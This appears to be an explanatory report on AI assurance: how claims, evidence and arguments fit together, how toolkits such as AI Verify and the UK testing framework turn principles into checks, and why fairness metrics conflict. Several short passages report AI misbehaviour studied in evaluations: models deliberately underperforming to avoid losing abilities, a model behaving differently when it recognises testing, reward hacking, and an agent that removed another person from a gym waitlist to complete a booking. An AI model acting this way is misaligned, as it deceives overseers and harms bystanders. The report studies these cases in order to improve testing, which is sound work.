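# Assurance frameworks for AI systems: how claims are tied to tests and evidence

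## Claims, evidence and the reasoning between them

AI assurance means giving people such as regulators, customers, insurers or the general public justified confidence in a claim about an AI system, by showing them evidence and the reasoning that connects it to the claim. Claims range from modest ones, such as "this loan model makes about as many mistakes with women as with men", to very large ones, such as "this model could not help anyone build a biological weapon". An assurance framework lists the tests and documents that would justify such a claim.

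The word "assurance" comes from accountancy and has since spread to cyber security, quality management and AI, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introduction to AI Assurance* (2024). The guide distinguishes trust from justified trust, which rests on reliable evidence. People can trust an untrustworthy system or refuse to use a trustworthy one.

### The parts of an assurance case

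The standard vocabulary is in ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), whose final draft defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". The other terms hang on that one:

- A **claim** is a true-or-false statement that some clearly defined property stays within stated limits, for a stated time and under stated conditions. It also states how much uncertainty is acceptable.
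- **Evidence** is the data that an argument refers to, for example the results of tests, inspections, simulations or audits.
- An **argument** explains why the evidence, together with some assumptions, supports the claim.
- An **assurance case** is all of this in a form that someone else can check. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. They often draw the argument as a diagram, in notations such as Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) or Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE).

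ISO/IEC/IEEE also require the argument in an assurance case to be sound, which means that the conclusion follows from the premises and the premises are true. A case with valid logic therefore still fails if one of its assumptions is false.

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, and tells its regulator that the model is fair. That claim is too vague to check. A checkable version is that, among applicants who would repay, the share that the model wrongly refuses will differ by at most 2 percentage points between group X and group Y over the coming year. Other definitions of fairness exist and can conflict with this one. The bank tests the model and finds that it wrongly refuses 5% of the applicants who would repay in group X and 9% in group Y (rates taken from an illustration in *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a UK government framework for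 AI in public services). The gap is 4 points, so the claim is false. The bank retrains the model and tests it again, and the gap is now 1 point.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes what goes wrong when one of the parts is missing, and its account applies to the bank as well as to the military.

With no evidence, the regulator has only the bank's word.

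Without a claim, the bank can hand over many accurate figures and still not show whether the model is fair, because nobody fixed in advance how large a gap would count as unfair. The bank could even present its first, failing result as good news by reporting that the model approves more than 90% of good applicants in both groups, which is true but hides the gap between 95% and 91%.

A missing argument is the hardest to notice. The bank now has a precise claim and a measured gap of 1 point. But it only knows whether people repay if it has lent to them, so its test data consist of past borrowers. If the bank's old process was harder on group Y, only the safest applicants from that group got loans, and the group's measured rate of wrongful refusals will be too low. The measurement can be correct for past borrowers and still be wrong for future applicants. A written argument would have to include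 the assumption that the two groups are similar, and then someone could challenge it.

Richard and colleagues are mainly concerned with the missing argument linking claims to evidence, because claims and evidence look like assurance even without one. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions that established methods make about the system under test, such as that it behaves repeatably and that old results stay valid. All eight hold less well for AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps using tools and memory.

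The words "over the coming year" in the bank's claim also need support. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. Assurance cases were developed for products that change slowly and under human management, and *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that autonomous AI systems do not follow that pattern. A bank that retrains its model every month has to repeat the test every month or argue that the old result still applies.

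### Tests, judgements and paperwork

*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* divides the work into three parts: testing generates evidence, evaluation interprets it, and assurance uses both to give confidence. For the bank, measuring 5% and 9% is testing, deciding that a 4-point gap is too wide is evaluation, and the case it puts to the regulator is assurance.

The term "evaluation" is used in different ways, which causes some confusion. Brundage and colleagues use it for any activity that measures or analyses a model or the organisation behind it, while researchers who work on advanced models routinely call the tests themselves "evaluations" or "evals".

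A technical test measures the model or system itself. A process check establishes that people followed a required practice, usually by looking at documents such as a signed risk assessment or a record of who approved the training data. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology lists two techniques that roughly match this distinction. A bias audit examines a system's inputs and outputs for unfair bias, while a compliance audit reviews whether an organisation kept to its own policies and to outside rules.

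The bank could pass a compliance audit without reducing its 4-point gap. If its policy requires a committee to review fairness before launch, the bank complies as long as the committee does so. Process checks like this are weak evidence about a model's behaviour but much better evidence about how it was tested. Without records, the regulator cannot know which version of the model produced the 1-point gap, or whether the bank ran the test ten times and reported the best result.

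### From nuclear plants to AI toolkits

Safety cases are decades older than AI assurance. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), a seminar paper by an Australian offshore safety official, traces the oldest of them to the nuclear industry and Britain's Nuclear Installations Act of 1965. The Act requires nuclear plants to have a licence, and a standard condition of the licence is that the operator produces and maintains an adequate safety case. The idea spread after an explosion at the Flixborough chemical works killed 28 people in 1974 and a major environmental accident occurred at Seveso in Italy in 1976. By 1984 British manufacturers with dangerous substances on site had to write safety reports. The offshore oil industry followed later, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the disaster made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases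 past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that every operator should have to submit a safety case to the regulator for each installation. Regulations to that effect followed in 1992, and the UK's Health and Safety Executive reviewed their early results in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995).

Older rules often prescribed the solution. Wilkinson gives the example of a 1965 regulation that barred anyone from using a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device. Under a safety case regime, the state instead sets a goal, and the operator has to work out how its installation meets that goal and defend the answer before an independent regulator that can stop the work.

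Wilkinson thought most of the benefit came from preparing the case. While writing one, the operator of a 1970s oil platform discovered long stretches of pressure-relief pipe with no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million on the fix. This anecdote comes from a supporter of the system, but the same paper also reports that some well-run installations submitted poor safety cases, and some poor installations submitted cases that made conditions look better than they were. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a related danger that safety professionals call "paper safety", where writers use the document only to confirm a conclusion they already hold.

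AI governance, by contrast, started with lists of values. The UK's list, in a white paper of March 2023, has five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology describes these as the "what" and leaves the "how" to assurance techniques and technical standards. A few months after the white paper, the UK government's *From principles to practice* (2023) asked how to test whether a system achieves such outcomes in practice, and announced a portfolio of assurance techniques as part of the answer. Singapore's government had already launched AI Verify, a toolkit that breaks principles into checks and tests, in 2022.

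The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in Britain alone that sell AI assurance, and concedes that the quality of what they sell is unclear. Outside assessors also report that they often cannot get the information they need about the systems they assess.

Since 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute has made safety cases a research topic, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have referred to them in their safety policies. Feakins and colleagues welcome the interest but think AI researchers use the name while leaving out much of the method. Engineers make an aircraft engine safe through careful decisions throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds at it are one step among many. The AI safety cases that Feakins and colleagues surveyed mostly argue that the developer looked for dangerous behaviour at the end of development and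 did not find any.

The criticism is fair, but AI developers have a difficulty that engine makers do not. They cannot yet tell how a model works by examining its internals, as Richard and colleagues note, so they rely mainly on observing how it responds to chosen inputs. They do make some design decisions that belong in a safety case, such as changing the training data to limit knowledge of weapons. But nobody designs a language model's grasp of chemistry the way an engineer designs a turbine blade. Safety cases for AI therefore depend heavily on claims that something is absent.

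### Four kinds of claim

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the best that exists; Brundage and colleagues include models up to one year behind the state of the art. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines red-teaming as an exercise in which people or automated systems attack a system as an adversary would, to find its weaknesses. A system card is the report that a developer publishes on the properties and risks of a new model or system.

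Claims about AI systems differ a great deal in how one could settle them.

| Claim | Example | What would show it true | What would show it false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bounded property | Wrongful refusals differ by at most 2 points between groups | A large enough sample from the right population | A sample of the same kind |
| Presence of an ability | The model can break into a certain kind of computer network | One genuine success | Ruling out every way of trying |
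| Absence of an ability (an "inability claim") | The model cannot break into such a network, even with tools and expert help | Ruling out every way of trying | One genuine success |
| Absence of a hidden objective | The model is not pursuing a goal that it conceals | No established method | Convincing signs of such a goal, in the model's behaviour or its internals |

The bank's claim is about an average over a population it can sample from, so more data narrows the uncertainty in both directions. An inability claim is about a maximum, the best the model could do under any prompt, with any tools, after any amount of effort by the user. Further testing can raise the best performance anyone has seen but can never lower it.

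A claim that a model can do something means that there is at least one way to get the model to do it, so one success is enough to establish the claim, provided that the success is genuine (the model did not find the answer in the test environment, for example). However, the success establishes only the ability that the test measured. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities for AI safety, cites a finding that frontier models surpass PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology lab protocols. That result does not by itself establish that a model could take a novice all the way to a weapon, which would need a separate argument connecting the proxy task to the real harm.

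A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because either the model lacks the ability or the testers did not find the way to bring it out. *Limitations*, a section of an online textbook on AI safety, gives the example of GPT-4, which at first appeared unable to play the video game Minecraft. It played effectively once a project called Voyager connected it to the game through suitable supporting software. Researchers call the effort to get a model to show its full ability "elicitation", and the strength of a claim that a model cannot do something depends on how well this was done.

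The *Singapore Consensus 2026* judges that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour an assessment finds is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. One of its examples is a public competition that produced more than 60,000 exploits against the safety guardrails of 19 AI systems already in production.

Bridge engineers also have to draw conclusions about cases they haven't tested, but they can calculate from mechanics how a beam that held ten tonnes will behave under nine. No comparable calculation lets AI testers infer from the prompts that failed to elicit a behaviour whether untried prompts would also fail. Failed attempts are still evidence, and a thousand by skilled testers with good tools are much stronger evidence than ten by beginners. The argument in an assurance case has to establish how much stronger. Some developers have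 decided that they cannot establish this. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each reported, for at least one model, that they could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities. This means that the developer lacks the evidence to claim that the capabilities are absent, which is a weaker conclusion than finding that the model has them.

A claim that a model has no hidden objective is even harder to support, because a model that has one could behave well during the test. *Limitations* describes experiments in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 deliberately did badly at arithmetic when the prompt indicated that high scores would lead their developers to remove abilities from them. This shows that models can underperform on purpose, but not how often they do so without such a prompt. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, also found that Claude 4.6 remarked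 so often on being evaluated that Apollo did not think its tests could give reliable evidence about the model's alignment, that is, whether it has the aims its developers intended.

Observing a model behave badly may not reveal why it did so. A false statement, for example, can come from a concealed goal or an ordinary mistake, and the output may look the same either way. This is the main reason to seek internal evidence, from a model's weights, activations or training history, alongside behavioural evidence from its outputs. *Limitations* goes further and treats access to outputs alone as insufficient for a rigorous evaluation.

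## How toolkits break principles into checks and tests

A bank that wants its loan model to be fair has to decide what to measure, how large a gap between groups to tolerate and which records to keep. Governments and research groups have published toolkits that do part of this work in advance by listing checks and tests for principles such as fairness or transparency. The toolkit documents are good evidence of how their designers meant to connect principles with tests, but not that companies using them end up with better systems.

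### Inside AI Verify

Singapore's AI Verify is a convenient example because its whole checklist is public. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched the toolkit in May 2022 for "traditional" AI, meaning models that classify or predict rather than generate text or images. DBS Bank, Google, Microsoft and Singapore Airlines were among the companies consulted. The current version dates from 29 May 2025 and also covers generative AI, according to *AI Verify Testing Framework*, a web page from the AI Verify Foundation, the IMDA subsidiary that runs the project.

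*AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI* (IMDA and AI Verify Foundation, 2025) is a checklist that starts from 11 principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human agency and oversight, and a broad one covering inclusive growth, society and the environment. Each principle has several outcomes, and each outcome has one or more processes, which are steps for the company to take. Each process comes with the evidence or metrics that would validate it. The company answers Yes, No or N/A (not applicable) and can elaborate in a box beside the answer.

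There are 112 of these entries. Here are two of them, slightly shortened:

| Field | Entry 5.1.1, under security | Entry 7.1.1, under fairness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | "Raise awareness and competency on security risks" | "Carry out a quantitative analysis to measure algorithmic fairness" of predictions against the ground truth |
| Process | Give "adequate training and guidance on the security risks of AI" to all personnel, including senior leaders | "AI system owner decides on the fairness metrics for the sensitive feature", then measures how error rates differ across groups |
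| Evidence or metrics | Evidence: "Internal documentation", such as training records, attendance records, assessments or certifications | Metrics: "Values obtained from technical tools", with documented results from a tool such as AI Verify's own |
| Answer | Yes, No or N/A, with elaboration | Yes, No or N/A, with elaboration |

The ground truth is the actual outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid. A sensitive feature is an attribute such as gender or race. The security entry is a process check, and the fairness entry is a technical test.

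Only five of AI Verify's 112 entries are labelled "technical testing": one each under explainability, safety and robustness, and two under fairness. No single system gets all five tests, because some entries apply only to traditional AI and others only to generative AI. Traditional models like the bank's and generative systems like chatbots both get technical tests of robustness and fairness. Only traditional models are also tested for explainability (how much each input contributed to a decision), and only generative systems for safety. The other seven principles, including security, are checked entirely through documents.

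That count understates how much testing AI Verify involves. Another 22 entries call for "internal documentation of physical testing", which often means that the company ran a test and kept the record. To check repeatability, for example, the company gives the model the same input several times and sees whether the outputs stay within limits that the system's owner accepts. But the label also covers tracking source code versions, so a reader cannot tell from the label alone whether anyone tested the model.

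The owner is largely free to choose the fairness metric, and the choice can change how a result looks. The checklist names ten metrics for models that sort people into classes, including parity of false negative rates (here, creditworthy applicants whom the model refuses) and parity of true positive rates (creditworthy applicants whom it approves). For the bank's first model, with refusals of 5% and 9% and approvals of 95% and 91%, the difference is 4 percentage points on either metric. But if the bank reports ratios, the same results give 0.96 for approvals, which looks close to equal, and 0.56 for refusals, which looks very unequal.

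AI Verify sets no threshold for any of this. One entry has the company monitor breaches of its fairness thresholds after launch, but the company has to set those thresholds itself. AI Verify also has no formula for combining the 112 answers, no total score and no pass mark. The website counts completed checks under each principle (a new user sees "0 of 17 checks" for safety), but this count only measures progress through the form.

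### What the generative AI update changed

The 2025 version has ten entries that apply only to generative AI. These include labelling AI content, tracing where content came from, re-evaluating models after fine-tuning, blocking illegal material, checking citations and detecting personal data in outputs. Most are process checks, but two are technical tests, one for safety and one for harms to particular groups. Both tests work differently from the older fairness test.

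The older test compares a model's predictions with known outcomes and produces an error rate. A chatbot's answers often have no known outcome to compare them with, so the company chooses benchmarks suited to the application, runs them, and has red-teamers attack the system. People such as the system's owner, the product manager and the risk team then decide whether the scores are acceptable.

The checklist puts that decision after the tests, which is a weakness. A team with a launch date and a set of mediocre scores has every reason to conclude that mediocre is acceptable. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) has a better order. The kit, which drew on a pilot in which more than 30 companies tested real applications, is a set of voluntary guidelines for applications built on large language models (LLMs). It has three steps:

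1. Identify the relevant risks, decide how much testing they need and set thresholds.
2. Test the application's outputs, then its components.
3. Compare the results with the thresholds and decide what to fix.

IMDA describes AI Verify as a "process checklist" and presents the Starter Kit as a practical way to achieve two of its outcomes, regular safety testing and testing for bias. The kit covers five risks: hallucination and inaccuracy, bias in decisions, undesirable content, data leakage, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. For bias, it describes two kinds of output test, parity testing, which compares statistics across groups, and perturbation testing, which changes one attribute of a case and checks whether the decision changes. For data leakage, testers look at what kinds of sensitive data come out, how often and how easily. Because an application could avoid leaks by refusing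 every request, they also check whether it has become too cautious to help its users.

The kit recommends public benchmarks for some common situations but none for bias or data leakage, because each use has its own definition of fairness and each application has access to different sensitive data. Several of the benchmarks it lists for Singapore and South-East Asia were still in development when the kit came out in January 2026. IMDA also rejects a universal threshold. Each organisation has to set its own, because a medical diagnosis application needs to be more accurate than one that answers general customer enquiries.

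None of this does much to support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. AI Verify mentions offensive cyber capabilities and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information. One entry, for example, includes assessing before deployment whether people could misuse the model in these areas. But the evidence it requires is documentation of a monitoring process. It names no test for these abilities and does not specify how hard the company should try to elicit them, so a Yes means only that the company has a process for looking. No entry concerns hidden objectives. These gaps are understandable in a toolkit aimed largely at companies that build applications, often on someone else's model, but a completed AI Verify checklist is not evidence about whether a model has dangerous abilities or hidden objectives.

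### Checking what an agent did along the way

An AI agent can reach an acceptable result through unacceptable actions. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes an agent in Australia that was asked to book a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A test that checked only whether the user got into the class could have passed this agent.

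IMDA announced its Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability on 14 October 2026, along with two other safety initiatives covered in AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). It extends the January kit for LLM applications. It also builds on Singapore's January governance framework for agentic AI, which IMDA updated in May with real-world case studies, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*.

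The new kit guides organisations through identifying risks, designing tests, analysing logs of the agent's actions, monitoring its behaviour and validating its safeguards. Chee reports that testers check which tools the agent used, what information it accessed, what it decided and whether it did anything wrong or unauthorised. They also check whether it kept to its permissions and whether the safeguards worked. More than 20 companies that deploy or test agents, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel, advised on the kit.

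Some of these checks are much easier to settle than others. If an organisation lists the databases an agent may open, testers can compare the log with the list and get a definite answer. It is harder to judge whether the agent's intermediate decisions were sensible, because there is usually no list of sensible decisions to compare them with. The gym agent may well have stayed within its written permissions, if nobody had forbidden tampering with a waitlist.

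### Other ways to get from principles to tests

The UK's cross-government testing framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, starts from 21 quality attributes rather than AI Verify's 11 principles. Some, such as fairness and accountability, also appear in AI Verify, while others, such as maintainability and compatibility, come from ordinary software engineering. The framework suggests tests for each attribute. For reliability, these include stress tests, endurance tests and fault injection, in which testers deliberately cause errors to see how the system responds. Two tables show at which stage of a project each attribute matters and which of nine testing modules covers it.

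Teams choose modules based on the type of system, its use and the level of risk, according to CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), a UK government blog post. The government testers who wrote the framework published a beta version in June 2025, and its review log runs to the end of August.

Under the UK framework, a team writes down target values while planning the project and fills in a scorecard after testing. In the framework's example, the system passes on accuracy because it met a 90% target, and on speed because it took an average of 800 milliseconds, under the one-second limit. It also has two security vulnerabilities, one of which needs a fix. The results stay separate, so high accuracy cannot make up for a security vulnerability. The test report usually ends with a recommendation to deploy the system, deploy it with conditions or send it back for more work.

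A scorecard like this gives a reader much more information about the system than a column of Yes answers, because each line can show a target and a result. But it doesn't make results comparable across departments, because each team sets its own targets. Even in the framework's own examples, the sample scorecard shows a pass on fairness with no significant disparity above 3%, while a sample annual audit reports differences within 2%. The framework calls for someone to sign off any remaining disparity and give a reason.

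The UK framework also has an attribute for reward hacking, where a system exploits the way it is scored instead of achieving its goal. The framework's example is a cleaning robot that stays near its charging dock instead of cleaning the floor. Testers can catch this by checking the floor, but a model that concealed its goal and cleaned well during the test would be much harder to catch.

The German VCIO model is named for its values, criteria, indicators and observables. VDE, a German engineering association that also develops standards, published a version of it in 2022 as VDE SPEC 90012. For the value of transparency, a criterion might be the documentation of training data, an indicator might be whether the data's origin is recorded, and the observables would be the possible answers, ranked from a complete record to none. An assessor picks the answer that fits each indicator, then combines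 the answers into a grade from A to G for each value, similar to an energy label. The specification defines the levels but leaves buyers or regulators to decide which level is good enough for a particular use. Graded answers give more information than Yes or No, but many observables still describe what the developer documented, so a good grade can have the same weakness as a completed checklist.

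COMPL-AI relies much more heavily on measurement. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, translated broad requirements of the European Union's AI Act into technical requirements for language models, attached benchmarks to them and ran the suite on 12 prominent models. The researchers choose the metrics, so developers cannot pick ones that flatter their models. Each benchmark gives a score between 0 and 1, and the suite averages the scores under each requirement. There is no legal pass mark, because the Act does not state its requirements as benchmark scores. The researchers found shortcomings in the models, particularly in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness. They also found that some benchmarks were inadequate, and a requirement's score looks just as exact when its benchmarks are poor.

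*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for the US Department of Defense, starts with a claim rather than a list of principles. The claim is that the system, when people use it within its set limits, will do its intended job and will not create unacceptable risks at any stage of its life. The developer chooses how to assess risk and builds a structured argument for the claim, and the relevant stakeholders decide whether they are confident enough to accept it. The framework also requires a plan for keeping the claim true after deployment.

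A crosswalk is a table that matches items in one framework with similar items in another. IMDA and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released one in 2023 between AI Verify and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and another in 2025 for the part of that framework on generative AI. AI Verify Foundation says the crosswalks are meant to make it easier for businesses that operate in both Singapore and the US to meet their AI safety obligations in each country. AI Verify also has a mapping to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI.

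A crosswalk matches items on the same subject, which can save a company from collecting the same document twice. But it adds no test or threshold, and evidence for one item may not be enough for the other. If another framework limited the bank's gap to 2 points, a Yes under AI Verify's fairness entry would not satisfy that requirement. Common test methods would help more. Singapore has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red-teaming for generative AI. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* presents it as a way to make results reproducible and comparable.

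The methods differ most in who makes the important choices:

| Method | Who chooses the metric | Who sets the threshold | How results combine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Verify | The system's owner | The owner and colleagues | No combination; each entry has its own answer |
| Starter Kit for LLM applications | The organisation, with some recommended benchmarks | The organisation, before testing | Results against thresholds, then a decision on whether the application meets its baseline |
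| UK framework | The project team, from suggested tests | The project team, during planning | Scorecard, then a recommendation on deployment |
| VCIO | The specification's authors | Buyers or regulators | A grade from A to G for each value |
| COMPL-AI | The researchers who built it | Nobody | Averages of benchmark scores |
| US defence framework | The developer | The stakeholders who accept the risk | A structured argument for one overall claim |
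| Crosswalks | Whoever chose it in the original framework | Whoever set it in the original framework | No results to combine |

In AI Verify, the Starter Kit and the UK framework, the organisation under assessment picks both the metric and the threshold. This makes sense because the organisation knows the application best and one limit would not suit every use. But an outsider can learn very little from "we met our safety threshold" unless the organisation also publishes the threshold and its reasons for choosing it.

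### What a completed checklist establishes

A completed checklist establishes that the company says it followed certain practices and, if someone inspects the documents, that it recorded them. It does not establish that the system has the property the principle describes. AI Verify's fairness principle, for example, is that AI should not result in "unintended and inappropriate discrimination", but the first outcome listed under it is carrying out a quantitative analysis. The bank achieves this outcome by running the analysis, so it can truthfully answer Yes whether the gap is 4 points or 1.

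So technical tests can have the same problem as the documentary entries. A reader who sees only the Yes learns no more from a technical test than from a process check. The bank's result is in the test report that supports the answer, and a regulator has to read that report to learn about the model.

Another problem with the documentary entries is that the evidence they accept can be too weak to show that the outcome was achieved. The security entry's outcome is staff competence, but it accepts attendance records, which show only that staff attended. It also accepts assessments, which would be better evidence, but a company can choose whichever is easier. A company can also easily answer "N/A", because the instructions ask for an elaboration only "if necessary".

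For other entries, a document is nearly all the evidence needed. For example, one transparency outcome is that users have a way to report harm to the company. A description of the reporting process, plus a quick check that it works, is more or less enough to show this, because the outcome is itself a practice. AI Verify is therefore much better at supporting claims about how a company behaves than about how its model behaves.

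The toolkits' designers can reasonably reply that they never offered a certificate. When Singapore launched AI Verify in 2022, the government said it could not guarantee that a system tested with it would be free from risks or bias. The Starter Kit is voluntary, and the UK framework describes itself as "not a checklist or a rigid standard". On this view, a toolkit is meant to help companies test their systems and report the results, so that others can judge whether those results are good enough. IMDA has also begun to accredit testing firms, which should improve the quality of the tests but not the choice of threshold.

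The reply works if those other people can see the results. One entry in AI Verify recommends sharing reports with users and authorities while protecting intellectual property. But a company can announce that it has completed AI Verify without disclosing the results, and many customers would assume it had passed.

Publishing every number would still not deal with failures that no single category covers. Kapusta and colleagues give the example of a robot that goes through separate security and safety reviews. The penetration testers look for familiar software flaws, and the safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable. Neither group considers that an attacker could make the robot move dangerously by feeding its sensors a misleading input, such as a printed pattern designed to fool its vision model. The robot can therefore be unsafe even if both reviews are accurate. Someone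 has to be responsible for the claim that the whole robot is safe, and for working out whether the two reviews together are enough to support it.

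## Fairness and robustness, from claim to measured number

When a company answers Yes on a checklist, the result itself is in a test report. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023) is a sample of such a report, for an invented firm, ABC Company, and a mock model that predicts whether a loan applicant will default. The sample dates from June 2023, and the checklist has changed since then. The sample's checklist answers are placeholders that mostly cycle through Yes, No and Not Applicable, but it reports measured numbers for two claims, that the model is fair and that it is robust.

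### A sample report on a mock credit model

ABC Company completed 85 process checks and answered Yes to 32, No to 29 and Not Applicable to 24. The report also shows "3 / 3" for technical tests, which means that the software finished running its explainability, robustness and fairness tests, not that the model did well on them.

The fairness test compares two genders, coded 0 and 1, on two metrics that the company chose. The false discovery rate is the share of the model's predictions of a class that are wrong. It differs between the genders by 0.04 for class 0 and 0.01 for class 1. The negative predictive value is the share of correct predictions among applicants whom the model places outside the class. It differs by 0.006 for class 0 and 0.026 for class 1.

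As with the checklist, the company sets the limit. The report gives 0 as the ideal but recommends no further action if the company considers a gap "negligible and acceptable".

These four gaps should form two equal pairs. The model has only two classes, so anyone it doesn't place in class 1 is in class 0. Within each gender, the false discovery rate for class 0 and the negative predictive value for class 1 therefore add up to 1, and their gender gaps must be the same size. The report gives 0.04 for one and 0.026 for the other. The remaining two gaps should also match, but the report gives 0.01 and 0.006. The annex also swaps the definitions of the false positive and false negative rates. These errors matter little in a demonstration, but a customer told only that the fairness test was complete could not have noticed them.

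There are no margins of error either. If the fairness test used the same 2,500 applicants as the robustness test, split evenly by gender and predicted class, each rate would be based on about 625 people. Chance alone could then produce a gap of up to about 5 percentage points.

The model also takes gender and race as two of its eight inputs. The report's introduction describes fairness partly as making the same decision "even if an attribute is changed". Comparing error rates between genders does not test this, and a perturbation test on the gender code would be needed. The checklist has an entry for that kind of assessment, which ABC Company answered "Yes" with the explanation "This is a sample elaboration".

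### Why fairness metrics conflict

The usual fairness metrics all come from sorting the people in each group into four boxes. Suppose a bank refuses everyone whom its model predicts will default. True positives (TP) are refused applicants who would have defaulted, and false positives (FP) are refused applicants who would have repaid. True negatives (TN) are approved applicants who repay, and false negatives (FN) are approved applicants who default. "Positive" here means a predicted default, so a wrongful refusal is a false positive. (In the earlier AI Verify example, approval was the positive outcome, which made the same refusal a false negative.)

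| Metric | Formula | Meaning for the bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | Share refused among people who would repay |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (FN + TP) | Share approved among people who would default |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of refused applicants who would default |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP), or 1 − PPV | Share of refused applicants who would repay |
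| Negative predictive value (NPV) | TN / (TN + FN) | Share of approved applicants who repay |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | Share of all applicants refused |

A fairness criterion requires one or more of these to be equal across groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses the standard names: error rate balance means equal FPR and equal FNR, predictive parity means equal PPV, and statistical parity means equal selection rates. Models that give a risk score can also be held to calibration, which requires a given score to correspond to the same chance of default in every group.

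All of these sound reasonable, but a model usually can't satisfy them together. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that would default. The model correctly refuses a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group and wrongly refuses a share (1 − p) × FPR. PPV is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two, and rearranging this gives Chouldechova's equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

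If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Suppose PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in both groups, with base rates of 0.3 and 0.5:

| Per 1,000 applicants | Group X (p = 0.3) | Group Y (p = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would default | 300 | 500 |
| Would repay | 700 | 500 |
| Correctly refused | 240 | 400 |
| Wrongly refused | 60 | 100 |
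| PPV | 240/300 = 0.8 | 400/500 = 0.8 |
| FNR | 60/300 = 0.2 | 100/500 = 0.2 |
| FPR | 60/700 ≈ 0.086 | 100/500 = 0.20 |

A refusal is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but a creditworthy applicant from group Y is more than twice as likely to be refused.

The bank could try to fix this by lowering group Y's false positive rate to 0.086. If it keeps FNR at 0.2, PPV in group Y rises to about 0.90, so predictive parity fails. If it keeps PPV at 0.8 instead, the model has to miss about 66% of the people in group Y who would default.

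The best-known dispute over this concerned COMPAS, a tool made by the company Northpointe that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides' figures were correct. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. By the equation, if both groups had the same PPV and FNR, this difference in base rates alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants.

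Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result in 2016. As *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) restates it, predictive parity and error rate balance can both hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

Practitioners rarely need exact equality, though. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Possibility of Fairness* that if a small margin of error is allowed, many models can satisfy parity in FNR, FPR and PPV at once, even when base rates differ moderately. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real-world datasets in which the theory often overstated the practical trade-offs.

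How much a margin helps depends on the base rates. Suppose the bank allows gaps of up to 2 points on all three metrics. With base rates of 0.45 for group X and 0.50 for group Y, the bank can meet this limit. Group X could have a PPV of 0.80, an FNR of 0.20 and an FPR of 0.164, and group Y could have 0.814, 0.21 and 0.18. With base rates of 0.3 and 0.5, the bank can't meet the limit at this level of accuracy. Even if both of group Y's error rates are 2 points higher than group X's, its PPV is 0.88, which is 8 points above group X's.

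*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) turns this into a general bound for risk scores. A weighted sum of the gaps in calibration and in average scores must be at least the difference in base rates multiplied by the average distance between score and outcome. If that average distance is 0.3, the weighted sum must be at least 0.06 for base rates of 0.3 and 0.5, but only 0.015 for base rates of 0.45 and 0.50. So I don't think the impossibility result is a reason to give up on meeting several criteria, but a bank whose groups have very different base rates does have to choose between them.

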